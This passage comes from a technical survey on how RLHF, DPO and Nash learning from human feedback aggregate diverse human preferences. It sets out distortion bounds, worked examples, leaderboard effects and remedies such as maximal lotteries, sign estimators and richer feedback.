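For large β, the lower bound is (1 − o(1)) · β, so its ratio to β approaches 1, while the upper bound is about β²/4. The bounds are close when people choose inconsistently but far apart when people rarely make mistakes. The upper bound assumes unlimited data. With n users, there is an additional error that shrinks roughly as 1/√n and is larger if annotators rarely see some of the responses.

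### A winner that is worse than a random draw

The lower bound comes from a population with two small minorities and a nearly indifferent majority. These are rounded values for β = 4.6.

| Group | Share of users | Utility of a | Utility of b | Utility of c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First minority | 2.3% | 0.57 | 1 | 0 |
| Second minority | 1.8% | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Majority | 95.9% | 0 | 0 | 0.0101 |
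| Average | | 0.031 | 0.023 | 0.010 |

Response a wins exactly half its comparisons with b, while c wins about 50.01% of its comparisons with b. Suppose b makes up 99% of the draws. The Borda scores then depend almost entirely on how each response does against b, so c ranks first and RLHF selects it, although a is 3.1 times as good. A typical draw from μ is also more than twice as good as c.

Direct comparisons between a and c would have favored a, which wins 50.7% of them, but the developer collects hardly any. If μ were uniform, a would have the highest Borda score and RLHF would lose no welfare. As in the constructions behind the general lower bound, all the utilities are small on average, and choosing c over a reduces welfare by only 0.02 in absolute terms.

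### When the developer chooses pairs together

The upper bound assumes that the two responses in a pair are independent draws from μ. A developer may instead choose them together, for example by comparing each new version of an answer with the previous one. Gölz and colleagues show that RLHF's loss then has no upper limit, at any β.

Their example has three equal groups of users and a chain of responses. The first response is worth 1/3 to everyone. Each later response takes everything from the group that liked the previous one best and gives each of the other two groups a little less than half of that amount. At β = 4.6 the chain begins like this:

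| Response | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average | Win rate against the previous response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.333 | |
| a₂ | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.326 | 50.7% |
| a₃ | 0.22 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.308 | 51.9% |
| a₄ | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.270 | 54.3% |

Each response wins a majority against its predecessor because two groups gain and only one loses. The losing group loses more than the other two gain together, so average utility falls with each step. The new response still wins because the logistic curve limits how much the losing group's strong preference counts.

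If annotators compare almost only neighbouring responses, the reward model can match all of these win rates with rewards that rise along the chain, putting a₄ 0.28 above a₁. Annotators would prefer a₁ to a₄ 56% of the time if they compared the two directly. They rarely do, so that comparison has almost no influence on the fit, and RLHF picks the last response in the chain.

The loss is unbounded because average utility approaches zero as the chain gets longer. But the decline is slow. At β = 4.6, average utility takes a chain of roughly 260 responses to fall by a factor of ten, and every step has to take utility from whichever group is best off at that point. A developer is unlikely to follow that pattern for long by accident. The example is therefore stronger evidence that a good score against recent rivals can hide a gradual decline than that real projects lose unlimited welfare.

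### Leaderboards

The bounds without a KL limit also apply to leaderboards, which do not train anything. On Chatbot Arena, as Gölz and colleagues described it in 2025, a user submits a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous language models and picks the better one. The scores fitted to these choices in effect rank the models by Borda score.

Gölz and colleagues apply their bounds by replacing the population of users with a population of pairs of users and prompts. A language model's average utility, which they call its usability, is then how well it serves a random user with a random task. The earlier example with a 15% minority carries over. Model P might give slightly better answers to the casual questions that make up 85% of prompts, while only model Q can solve the hard programming tasks that make up the rest. P can then win the vote and rank first even though Q has the higher usability.

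With many models and independently drawn pairs, the top-ranked model's usability could be lower than another model's by a worst-case factor of between 3.15 and 5.5. These bounds no longer hold if the site chooses pairs in a correlated way. Gölz and colleagues consider this a concern because Chatbot Arena showed new and highly ranked models more often than others. They do not estimate how much this affected any actual ranking, and they leave open whether adaptive sampling makes the distortion worse in practice. They suggest maximal lotteries or Copeland's rule, which might depend less on the sampling.

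A leaderboard can reduce the problem by publishing separate rankings for different kinds of task. In the example, Q would come first for programming and P for casual questions, and users could consult the ranking for their task. Users with the same kind of task would still disagree.

### How a KL limit can make the loss exponential

Without a KL limit, RLHF only needs the reward model to rank a good response first. A limit may prevent the policy from choosing that response, in which case the outcome depends on how the reward model ranks the others. Gölz and colleagues use this dependence to construct problems in which RLHF's distortion grows exponentially in β.

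The construction has three responses, or three kinds of response. The following version uses β = 4.6.

| | Share of users | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority's utility | 5% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Majority's utility | 95% | 0.22 | 0 | 1 |
| Average utility | | 0.209 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Win rate against c | | 5.1% | 5.9% | |

Response c is by far the best. Response a is about four times as good as b and wins 70% of their direct comparisons. But c makes up 99% of the draws from μ, so annotators almost never compare a with b. The reward model therefore learns about a and b mainly from how often each beats c.

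That is a poor way to compare them, because members of the majority nearly always choose c, whether the alternative is a or b. Their preference for a adds only 1.6 percentage points to a's overall win rate against c. The minority is indifferent between a and c but almost always chooses b over c, which adds 2.5 points to b's win rate. The fitted reward of b is therefore 0.12 higher than that of a, and the model predicts that a will win 47% of its comparisons with b instead of 70%. Three rewards cannot match all three win rates, so the fit is inaccurate for a and b, the pair that hardly occurs in the data.

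This mistake would do no harm if the policy could move to c, which has the highest reward. But suppose the reference policy produces a and b half the time each and c with a probability of only 10⁻⁴⁰. Raising a probability from almost nothing takes a lot of KL divergence, so with a limit of τ = 0.5 the policy cannot produce c often enough to matter, but it can raise either a or b to about 95%. RLHF raises b, and average utility falls from 0.13 before training to 0.06. The best policy within the same limit raises a and achieves 0.20, 3.5 times as much as RLHF.

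The loss grows quickly with β. As β rises, people make fewer mistakes and the majority's preference for a over b shows up less in comparisons with c, so a smaller minority is enough to put b ahead. In the full proof, the minority's share is 10/(10 + e^β) and the majority values a at 1/β. The average utility of b is of order e^(−β), while that of a is close to 1/β. (The proof sketch in the main text omits the minus sign, but the appendix has it.) The ratio of a's average utility to b's is e^β/(10β), which is about 2.2 at β = 4.6, 220 at β = 10 and 2.4 million at β = 20.

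These figures look worse as ratios than as differences. The average utility of a is always below 1/β, so at β = 10 the policy that RLHF should have chosen gives people an average utility of less than 0.1, and RLHF loses almost all of it.

An ordinary sampling procedure can produce a heavily unbalanced μ. The proof uses uniform draws from a list of responses that contains at least 4e^β copies of c, about 400 at β = 4.6. Many near-identical answers from a stronger model would have much the same effect if the model in training almost never wrote such answers itself.

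### DPO has the same losses

DPO makes the same mistake. With penalty weight λ, it chooses the policy that maximises

Σ log σ(λ · log(π(winner)/π_ref(winner)) − λ · log(π(loser)/π_ref(loser)))

Setting r(x) = λ · log(π(x)/π_ref(x)) turns DPO's formula into the one for fitting a reward model. DPO therefore finds a policy proportional to π_ref(x) · e^(r(x)/λ), where r is the reward that RLHF would have fitted. In the idealised setting of Gölz and colleagues, where a policy can take any form, every bound for RLHF also holds for DPO.

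The policy that maximises average utility under a KL penalty would have AvgUtil(x) in the exponent instead of r(x). *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) traces the difference to a step in DPO's derivation that writes the probability of a vote in terms of a single difference in reward. When people disagree, the average difference does not determine that probability, because the same average can come from many mild preferences or a few strong ones. Without a KL limit, the bounds also apply to IPO, a method related to DPO that optimises the Borda score directly.

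### The role of the mismatch

The exponential example requires μ and the reference policy to differ enormously. Gölz and colleagues acknowledged this and left open what happens when the two are the same. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) studies that case. Nika Haghtalab co-wrote both papers.

Oko and colleagues analyse RLHF with reward clipping, which confines rewards to a limited range, and prove upper and lower bounds on distortion for several strengths of KL regularisation. In what they call a representative regime, distortion is of order β · B up to logarithmic factors, where B is an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probabilities under μ and under the reference policy. If the two distributions are identical, distortion is of order β, and no method can improve on that by more than a constant factor. They conclude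 that exponential welfare loss results from the mismatch between μ and the reference policy and is not a fundamental property of RLHF.

The three-response example shows how much the mismatch matters. When the reference policy produces c with probability 10⁻⁴⁰, the log ratio is about 92. If it instead produces c 1% of the time and everything else stays the same, the log ratio falls to 4.6. The reward model still ranks b above a, but RLHF can now use most of its KL allowance to raise the probability of c to about 22%, and average utility increases from 0.14 to 0.31. The best permitted policy achieves 0.32, only about 5% more.

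The two papers are consistent. The proof of exponential loss gives c a reference probability below e^(−2e^β), so B must exceed about 200 at β = 4.6 and 44,000 at β = 10. A loss that is exponential in β can still be moderate relative to a B that large. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* describes the loss as "relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme" and presents its results as theoretical support for using RLHF.

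That support is limited, because a statement about order leaves out a constant factor and so does not show whether a developer with β = 4.6 and no mismatch risks losing a factor of 3 or 15. The lower bound of 3.15 still applies to unclipped RLHF in that case, since without a KL limit the reference policy makes no difference and one can set it equal to μ. By the same argument, if the order-β guarantee extends to training with neither clipping nor a KL limit, it closes the gap between β and β²/4.

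B can also be large for long responses even if the two distributions look similar. A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the log ratio for the whole response is the sum of the log ratios for its tokens. An average log ratio of 0.1 per token adds up to 50 over 500 tokens. Grouping responses that mean the same thing never increases the largest log ratio and usually reduces it a lot, but someone has to decide which differences matter to users.

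### Which training practices create a mismatch

If the reference policy generates the responses that annotators compare, there is no mismatch, at least before any filtering. The textbook version of RLHF works this way in its first round.

In later rounds, the developer may collect new comparisons from the latest version of the model but still measure KL divergence from the original. Many of the new responses may then be ones the original model would hardly ever have written. Making the latest version the reference policy for the next round would remove this mismatch, although the model could then drift further from the original over several rounds.

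The mismatch is likely to be larger when the developer trains on someone else's data. Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, study methods such as DPO that learn from preferences among a fixed set of sampled responses, which other models or human writers may have produced. DPO can also use fresh responses from the model itself, and RLHF can use an old dataset, so the source of the comparisons matters more here than the choice between the two methods. Selecting pairs deliberately, for example by matching the best sampled response with the worst, creates a separate problem of correlated pairs, even if every response comes from the reference policy.

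Outside responses can still be useful, because a model's own samples may contain few excellent answers and annotators cannot prefer an answer they never see. Comparisons with a stronger model's answers can show what people want, but they give little information about which of the trained model's own answers is better. Developers can get both kinds of information by also collecting enough direct comparisons between the trained model's own answers.

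It is also possible to correct the fit afterwards. Weighting each comparison by

π_ref(x) · π_ref(y) / (μ(x) · μ(y))

makes the reward model fit the data as if both responses had come from the reference policy. In the three-response example, almost all the weight would then fall on comparisons between a and b, and a would receive the higher reward. But those comparisons are so rare in the original data that the developer would need a very large sample, and for long texts a few comparisons could receive nearly all the weight.

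Even when μ matches the reference policy, another mismatch arises during training. As the policy improves, it produces responses unlike those the reward model learned from, and the reward model may score them inaccurately. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) analyses this error and the bias from clipping the log ratios in the KL penalty. More evaluation data does not remove that bias. In a real system, errors on unfamiliar responses add to the losses that the bounds of Gölz and colleagues describe.

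## Can a method that fits no reward model lose less?

In the three-response example, RLHF raises the wrong response because one score per response cannot match all three win rates. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) avoids this by using the win rates directly. Its distortion is exactly L/ℓ, or 2.35 at β = 4.6, and no method can guarantee a smaller factor from one comparison per user.

### A game between two lotteries

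The margin of x over y is the difference between their win rates:

M(x, y) = p(x ≻ y) − p(y ≻ x)

Imagine a game in which two players each pick a response, possibly at random, and the first player's payoff is the margin of their response over the other's. Both players have the same options, and whatever one gains the other loses. A maximal lottery is an equilibrium strategy in this game, which means a distribution p over responses with

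Σ p(x) · M(x, y) ≥ 0 for every response y

Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that a maximal lottery exists. Halpern and colleagues credit the idea to Kreweras in 1965 and its systematic development to Fishburn in 1984, and note that researchers in voting and machine learning have since rediscovered it under other names. If one response beats every other, the only maximal lottery is the one that always picks that response.

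Lotteries matter when majorities form a cycle. Suppose a beats b by 0.2, b beats c by 0.4 and c beats a by 0.6. Any fixed choice then loses to one of the other options, but a lottery that picks a with probability 1/3, b with probability 1/2 and c with probability 1/6 loses to none of them on average. The table shows how much each part of the lottery adds to its average margin.

| Opponent | From a (1/3) | From b (1/2) | From c (1/6) | Average margin |
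|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | −0.10 | +0.10 | 0 |
| b | +0.067 | 0 | −0.067 | 0 |
| c | −0.20 | +0.20 | 0 | 0 |

In a cycle of three, the lottery picks each response with probability proportional to the margin between the other two. This probability is not a rating of the response's quality. With μ uniform, for example, the lottery picks a twice as often as c, even though a has the lowest Borda score and c ties with b for the highest.

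People with consistent rankings could not produce margins this large. The three win rates of 60%, 70% and 80% add up to 210%, but a consistent ranking agrees with at most two of the three majorities, so the total cannot exceed 200%. Halving the margins leaves the lottery unchanged and makes the cycle possible with consistent rankings. For example, 35% of people could rank the responses a, b, c, 25% b, c, a, 20% c, a, b and 20% c, b, a.

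### From a lottery to a policy

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) applied this game to language models in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*. They train a preference model, which takes two responses to a prompt and estimates the probability that a random person prefers the first. With enough data and a flexible enough model, this estimate doesn't depend on how the developer sampled the pairs. They therefore expect that developers can keep a preference model and add new data to it between rounds of training, whereas a reward model has to be refitted because its scores depend on μ.

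The players now choose policies instead of responses. In the version of Gölz and colleagues, both must stay within the KL limit τ:

π_NLHF = the π that maximises [ min over π′ of Σ π(x) · π′(y) · M(x, y) ]

Without a binding limit, this is a maximal lottery. Munos and colleagues instead charge each player a penalty of λ times their own KL divergence from the reference policy, and prove that the game then has exactly one equilibrium. With win rates as payoffs, that equilibrium satisfies

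π(x) ∝ π_ref(x) · e^(p(x ≻ π)/λ)

where p(x ≻ π) is the average win rate of x against responses from the policy itself. If the opponents came from μ instead, the exponent would contain the Borda score. So the main change from Borda-based training is that a response has to do well against what the finished model would produce, and not against whatever the developer happened to sample.

The penalty also pulls the lottery towards the reference policy. In the cycle above, with a uniform reference policy and λ = 0.1, the equilibrium is about 24% a, 48% b and 28% c.

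### Approximating the equilibrium by self-play

For a short list of responses, linear programming finds a maximal lottery directly. A language model has too many possible responses for that, so developers train it against versions of itself. The simplest approach repeatedly replaces the current policy with the best reply to it, but this can cycle. In the example, the best reply to a is c, the best reply to c is b, and the best reply to b is a. Some older methods avoid cycling by averaging all past policies, but storing and sampling from many copies of a large model takes a lot of memory and computation.

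Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, needs only the current policy and the reference policy. Each step first mixes the two:

π_mix(x) ∝ π_t(x)^(1 − ηλ) · π_ref(x)^(ηλ)

It then raises the probability of responses that do well against the mixture:

π_(t+1)(x) ∝ π_mix(x) · e^(η · p(x ≻ π_mix))

Here η is the step size. If η shrinks at the right rate, the KL divergence of the equilibrium from the policy after T steps is at most 8/(λ²(T + 1)). With λ = 0.1, this bound falls to 0.1 after about 8,000 steps. The theorem assumes that each step updates every response's probability exactly. With a neural network, the developer samples one response from the current policy and one from the mixture, and uses the preference model's output as the reward in an ordinary reinforcement learning step.

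Other self-play methods choose the opponent or the update differently. The game-theoretic algorithms that *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) discusses all aim for the same regularised equilibrium, but differ in how efficiently and reliably they reach it.

### Why the loss is at most L/ℓ

The proof by Gölz and colleagues takes only a few lines. Let π* be the permitted policy with the highest average utility. The two players have the same permitted policies and opposite payoffs, so neither has an advantage and the value of the game is zero. An equilibrium policy therefore has an average margin of at least zero against every permitted opponent. Since π* is one such opponent,

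0 ≤ Σ π_NLHF(x) · π*(y) · [p(x ≻ y) − 1/2]

The linearisation lemma limits each term in brackets to β · (L · AvgUtil(x) − ℓ · AvgUtil(y)). Averaging over x and y gives

0 ≤ β · (L · AvgUtil(π_NLHF) − ℓ · AvgUtil(π*))

and so AvgUtil(π*)/AvgUtil(π_NLHF) ≤ L/ℓ.

The proof for RLHF uses the lemma twice, because it compares both the winner and the best response with a typical draw from μ. The proof for NLHF compares NLHF's policy directly with π*, even though the developer does not know which policy π* is.

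The proof does not use the distribution μ, because a pair's true win rate does not depend on how often annotators see it. As long as every pair has some chance of appearing, the bound holds even for correlated pairs, which can make RLHF's loss unlimited. The reference policy and the KL limit matter only because they determine which policies are permitted. Any closed and convex set of policies would work, so the bound also covers other ways of keeping the model close to its starting point, such as a limit on the χ² divergence.

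In the three-response example, c was out of reach and RLHF raised the probability of b. NLHF raises the probability of a instead, because a wins 70% of its direct comparisons with b. Average utility is then about 0.20, almost the highest the KL limit allows, compared with 0.06 under RLHF.

### What finite data add

With n users who each make one comparison, the guarantee loses an additive error of order

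(1/β) · √(log(mn)/(n · μ_min²))

plus a term that shrinks faster. Here μ_min is the probability of the response that annotators see least often. Its square appears because NLHF needs the win rate of every pair, including pairs of two rare responses.

This can be a serious obstacle. In the three-response example, c made up 99% of the draws. If a and b made up 0.5% each, only one in 20,000 comparisons would be between a and b. Distinguishing a 70% win rate from an even split by two standard errors takes about 25 comparisons of that pair, or about 500,000 comparisons in total. An unbalanced μ gives NLHF its largest theoretical advantage over RLHF, but also makes the comparisons NLHF needs scarce.

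Some pairs may never appear in the data. Brodkey and colleagues treat them as even in their simulations, while a neural preference model fills the gaps by generalising from similar pairs. Munos and colleagues acknowledge that a learned preference model can still depend on how the developer sampled the data. Gölz and colleagues' bound does not cover generalisation errors.

### A population that RLHF serves better

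NLHF's better worst case does not mean that it does better for every population. In the earlier example, 85% of people value A at 0.5 and B at 0.4, while 15% value A at 0 and B at 1. At β = 4.6, A narrowly wins the vote, although B has the higher average utility. We can now add a response C that everyone values at 0.

Without a KL limit, NLHF always produces A, which beats both alternatives. RLHF's choice also depends on how often A and B beat C. B does so 88% of the time and A only 85%, because the minority finds A as useless as C. If C makes up half of the draws from μ, B has the higher Borda score, so RLHF picks B and achieves about 15% more average utility than NLHF.

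In this example, comparisons with a useless response give some information about the intensity of preferences, which NLHF doesn't use. But RLHF's advantage depends on how often C is sampled. If C made up less than about 40% of the draws, RLHF would pick A too.

The difference between the two guarantees also depends on the data. Oko and colleagues showed that when μ matches the reference policy, RLHF with clipped rewards comes within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee. The case for NLHF is therefore strongest when a developer trains on enough comparisons of responses from sources other than the reference policy.

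### Random answers and near-copies

*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that when no response beats all the others, the equilibrium has to be random even without a KL penalty. Two people who ask the same question may then get conflicting answers. Setting the finished model to always give its most probable answer would remove the randomness, but also the guarantee. In the cycle, the model would always answer b, which loses to a by 60 to 40.

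Munos and colleagues see the randomness as an advantage when people disagree. In their example, the combined preferences of three types of people form a cycle among three responses. If the types are equally common, each response gets a third of the probability. If the first type makes up 32.3% of the population and the other two 33.8% each, the probabilities change only to 33.8%, 33.8% and 32.3%. RLHF without a penalty would put all the probability on one response, and a small shift in the population in the other direction would move all of it to another.

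That stability depends on the cycle. With only two responses, a maximal lottery puts all the probability on the one the majority prefers, even if that majority is only 51%, and switches completely when the majority does. NLHF does not divide probability in proportion to how many people support each response.

Duplicates cause fewer problems for maximal lotteries than for RLHF, where extra wordings of one answer can change the Borda winner. Exact copies only share the original's probability. But Halpern and colleagues warn that near-copies can change the lottery, however close they are. Suppose x and y tie, so that any mixture of them is a maximal lottery. If the developer adds a rewording of x that beats each of them in 50.1% of comparisons, the rewording takes all the probability, including any that y had. Such a jump requires a tie or near-tie. When the original lottery is unique, a close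 enough copy mainly takes probability from the response it resembles.

### Equilibria in large networks

The distortion bound applies to the exact equilibrium, and a developer who stops training early or uses a limited network does not reach it. If no permitted opponent beats the finished policy by more than a small average margin, the bound still holds with a small additive error. But nobody can verify that condition for a language model by checking every possible opponent.

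*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) gives an algorithm for NLHF whose final policy provably converges. The guaranteed rate is faster than earlier ones when one score per response explains most of the preferences, which is also when a reward model most easily fits the win rates. The paper describes a remaining computational difficulty as intrinsic to NLHF rather than to its algorithm.

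*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) makes the game smaller by limiting it to responses sampled from the language model, 64 per prompt in its main comparison. It uses a preference model to choose among them. This avoids retraining the language model, but every answer takes extra computation, and the method can't produce a response that the model did not sample.

### What the experiments measured

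Munos and colleagues tested NLHF on summaries of online posts. They trained all the models from the same starting point and had a large language model, PaLM 2, judge pairs of summaries. In Nash-MD, a mixing weight determines how close the training opponent is to the starting model.

| Opponent during training | Win rate against the RLHF model |
|---|---|
| Current policy (weight 0) | 48.9% |
| Mixture, weight 0.125 | 59.8% |
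| Mixture, weight 0.25 | 51.9% |
| Mixture, weight 0.375 | 56.1% |
| Mixture, weight 0.5 | 50.1% |
| Mixture, weight 0.625 | 43.6% |
| Mixture, weight 0.75 | 28.4% |
| Starting model (weight 1) | 14.8% |

An overview, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), cites the 59.8%, but that is the best result among twelve NLHF variants, four of which used averages of past policies. Only five of the twelve beat RLHF, and three of those won less than 52% of comparisons. Munos and colleagues state that they did not aim to show that either method is better, because the two rely on different learned models and they had not tuned the settings carefully. The ranking also depends on the opponent. Against the starting model, RLHF won 99.0% of comparisons and the best Nash-MD model won 98.2%, but the Nash-MD model beat RLHF when the two were compared directly.

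Later experiments mostly measure win rates against a fixed opponent. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) re-implements Direct Nash Optimization. This method repeatedly samples responses from the model, has another model rate them alongside a stronger teacher's responses, and trains on the resulting pairs. On AlpacaEval 2.0, three rounds raised the win rate against GPT-4o from 31.7% to 45.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 6.8% to 18.4% for Mistral 7B. These win rates are corrected for response length because the benchmark's automated judge tends to favour long responses.

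These gains are large, but they are relative to each model's own starting point, not to RLHF or DPO. Some of the improvement also comes from the teacher. Leaving out its responses was one of the tested changes that lowered performance by 6 to 10 percentage points.

Two other papers include DPO. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* compares its methods with a DPO-trained version of the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on three datasets. A language model judges each response against a reference answer, and a draw counts as half a win. *S-SPPO* (2026) compares training methods in a better controlled way, running iterative DPO and a self-play method with the same procedure for generating responses and training, so that only the objective differs. A small preference model, PairRM, labels the responses and determines which version of each model to keep. The final test is again AlpacaEval 2.0.

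None of these experiments measured welfare. A win rate can rise while average utility falls, as happens when a model switches from B to A in the example with the 15% minority. Using a single automated judge also removes most of the disagreement between people that the distortion bounds are about. The results are evidence that NLHF-type training can produce models that win comparisons, but they do not test whether it loses less welfare than RLHF.

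Simulations can test this because the researcher knows everyone's utilities. Brodkey and colleagues compare the average utility of an NLHF policy with that of the best policy within the same KL limit. They calculate both averages exactly instead of sampling responses, which avoids sampling error at that stage, but the comparison still depends on the utilities they assume.

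## What extra feedback would recover the lost welfare?

NLHF already achieves the best worst-case guarantee possible with one comparison per user. To improve on it, a developer has to assume more about the population or learn more from each person. Researchers have proposed remedies that range from a new fitting formula, which requires no extra work from annotators, to asking them how much better one response is than another.

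### Counting agreements instead of fitting odds

In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) keep ordinary comparisons and change only how the developer fits the reward model. In their motivating example, one option is worth 0 to everyone, and the alternative is worth 1 to a share α of users and −M to the rest. Utilities here are not limited to the range from 0 to 1, and β is 1. With α = 70% and M = 10, the alternative is worth −2.3 on average. It still wins 51% of comparisons, because its supporters pick it 73% of the time and its opponents almost never do. The standard fit therefore gives it the higher reward. Raising M increases the average harm without limit but barely changes the share of comparisons the alternative wins.

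The same paper shows whose preferences the standard fit underweights. Suppose utilities are linear in a response's features and the feature differences between paired responses follow a normal distribution. The fitted weights are then proportional to an average of the users' weights in which users count more the more variable their choices are, so people who nearly always know which response they want count least. For example, if half the users have weights of 2 and −1 on two features and the other half have 0 and 1, the true averages are 1 and 0. The first half choose more decisively and count only about two thirds as much, so the fit gives the second feature 0.23 times the weight of the first instead of none.

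The sign estimator looks for scores that agree with as many recorded choices as possible:

maximise Σ sign(r(winner) − r(loser))

It finds the correct order of average utilities if people's deviations from the average are symmetric, meaning that every deviation is as common as its exact opposite. Let t be the difference between the average utilities of x and y, and let e be a random user's deviation from that difference. The win rate of x is the average of σ(β(t + e)). If t is zero, opposite deviations cancel and the win rate is one half. The win rate rises with t, so the response with the higher average utility always wins the majority. Scores equal to the average utilities therefore agree with every majority, and no other scores can agree with more choices. The standard fit doesn't have this guarantee. In the example with two features, it gets the weights wrong even though the two halves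 are symmetric.

A small group with a lot at stake makes the distribution of preferences asymmetric, whereas economists often assume a normal distribution, which is symmetric. In the example with M = 10, 70% of users are 3.3 above the average and 30% are 7.7 below it. The harmful option wins the vote, so the sign estimator picks it too. If each response has its own free score and the developer draws pairs uniformly, the estimator amounts to the Kemeny rule, which chooses the ranking that agrees with the most votes. The lower bound of L/ℓ applies to it, as it does to any method that uses one comparison per person.

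The method also needs more data and is harder to compute. The error in the direction of the weights shrinks roughly as n^(−1/3), where n is the number of comparisons, so halving the error takes about eight times as many. Finding the exact optimum is NP-hard, and Aouad and colleagues replace the sign with a smooth curve that they make steeper during training.

They tested it on 200 "digital twins", language-model personas based on long interviews with real people. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each persona was to prefer either response in 43,834 pairs. The angle between the fitted weights and the true average weights fell from 63° with the standard fit to about 41°, and the share of pairs in the wrong order fell from 11.6% to 8.2%. When the researchers increased the variance of the personas' utilities twelvefold, that share fell from 18.2% to 11.2%. The personas' preferences did not satisfy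 the symmetry assumption, so the gain does not require it to hold exactly. But the "true" utilities were converted from GPT-4o-mini's probabilities with the Bradley-Terry formula, so the experiment assumes that choice probabilities reflect how much people care.

### Two answers from the same person

Annotators usually label many pairs, so a developer can link their answers by keeping an identifier with each label. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* uses such links to correct DPO. Let d be the difference in average utility between x and y, multiplied by β, and let V be the variance of this difference across users. Then

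p(x ≻ y) ≈ σ(d) + ½ · σ″(d) · V

where σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic curve. DPO in effect uses only the first term. The paper proves that standard fitting methods cannot estimate V from anonymous labels, but pairs of labels from the same person are enough. If a share q of people would pick x both times when asked twice, q − p² measures how much the probability of choosing x varies between people, and dividing by σ′(d)² gives an estimate of V. Nobody has to label the same pair twice, because a model trained on any two labels from one person can predict q.

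In a simulation with three types of user, DPO favoured a compromise, while the corrected version favoured two other kinds of response with higher average utility. But the correction cannot fix every vote that favours the response with lower average utility. Since σ″ is zero at d = 0, a modest correction widens the estimated gap between two responses without reversing it. In the earlier example with a 15% minority, at β = 4.6, the correction raises the estimate of d from 0.09 to 0.11, which still favours A, although the true value is −0.30.

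A developer could go further and have one representative of each type of user label every pair. Under the Bradley-Terry model, with k equally common types, multiplying the individual odds gives

P(all choose x) / P(all choose y) = e^(β · k · (AvgUtil(x) − AvgUtil(y)))

Unanimous panels therefore give the exact difference in average utility, but they can be rare. In the example with the 60% majority, a panel of five has three people who slightly prefer A and two who strongly prefer B. At β = 4.6, this panel is unanimous 5.7% of the time, and unanimous for A only about once in 44,000 panels. The paper proves that, with more than three types, a direct method such as DPO can find the best policy only if it ignores every divided panel. This holds for any loss that depends on the responses only through their probabilities under the policy and the reference policy.

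The researchers tested this loss on Llama 3 8B with three simulated types of annotator, who preferred long, short and medium-length texts. The share of test pairs ranked in the same order as their average rewards rose from 89.6% to 93.9% for reward models and from 67.4% to 71.7% for DPO. To build the training data, they redrew the three labels for each pair until all agreed, which would be expensive with human annotators. They suggest a more practical method, which is to train a reward model for each type, average the scores and use the result to relabel the data. This method uses the disagreements, but the developer has to know each annotator's type and train several models.

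### What two comparisons show about the mix of people

Linked answers can reveal much more when preferences have a known structure. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) assumes that utilities are linear in a response's features, that each person's weights form a vector of length 1, and that people choose without error. Under these assumptions, one comparison per person is enough to maximise average utility, which seems to contradict the lower bound.

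The difference arises because everyone's weight vector has length 1. Suppose the developer picks pairs whose feature differences point in every direction equally often, and always subtracts the loser's features from the winner's. For each person, the average of these differences points in the direction of that person's weights, and its length is the same for everyone. Averaging over the population therefore gives the direction of the average weights. The lower bound relies on a majority that barely cares about anything, which would require weight vectors much shorter than 1.

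A developer who cares about how utility is spread needs more feedback than one who cares only about the average. Halpern and colleagues describe results by Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis for Bradley-Terry choices, and by Ge and colleagues for error-free choices. In both settings, one comparison per person cannot distinguish a population that is indifferent between x and y from one split evenly between strong supporters of each, because every vote is tied in both populations. Under the Bradley-Terry model, two answers from the same person can tell the two populations apart, because people in the divided population answer more consistently.

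Under mild structural conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the full distribution of types, and therefore the best response under any chosen welfare measure. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* adds that the number of people needed grows only polynomially with the number of features and the desired precision. The conditions are necessary because, without them, repeated comparisons can fail to determine how responses rank by average utility.

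### Choosing the best of three

An annotator could also read three responses and pick a favourite. Suppose half of one population ranks them a, b, c and the other half ranks them c, b, a. In a second population, all six rankings are equally common. If annotators make no errors, every pairwise vote is tied in both populations. But when they choose among all three responses, nobody in the first population picks b, while a third of the second does.

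*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) studies populations in which how much a person likes one response can be related to how much they like another. According to Halpern and colleagues, asking people to pick the best of three responses instead of the better of two makes the paper's model of utilities essentially fully identifiable under certain structural conditions. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reports that Chidambaram and colleagues also recommend three-way or otherwise richer labels when the developer cannot observe which group an annotator belongs to.

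People's favourites don't fully show how strongly they prefer one response to another. In the divided population, suppose everyone values their favourite at 1 and their last choice at 0. Response b has the highest average utility if a second choice is worth more than 0.5 and the lowest if it is worth less. If people make no errors, they give the same best-of-three answers in both cases, so any information about intensity has to come from the assumed model of utilities.

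### How long people take to decide

People tend to decide quickly when one option is much better and slowly when the two are close. Halpern and colleagues cite work by Echenique, Fallah and Jordan that uses response times as information about how strong preferences are. An interface can record these times without asking users anything extra.

The drift-diffusion model, which psychologists use for simple choices, shows what they could add. In this model, evidence accumulates with random fluctuations until it reaches a threshold for one option, and it drifts faster when the utility gap t is larger. In its basic form, the resulting choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the average decision time for a gap t, relative to the time for a tie, is

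4 · (σ(βt) − 1/2) / (βt)

| Utility gap | Better response chosen, β = 4.6 | Relative time, β = 4.6 | Better response chosen, β = 100 | Relative time, β = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 61% | 0.98 | almost 100% | 0.20 |
| 1 | 99% | 0.43 | almost 100% | 0.02 |

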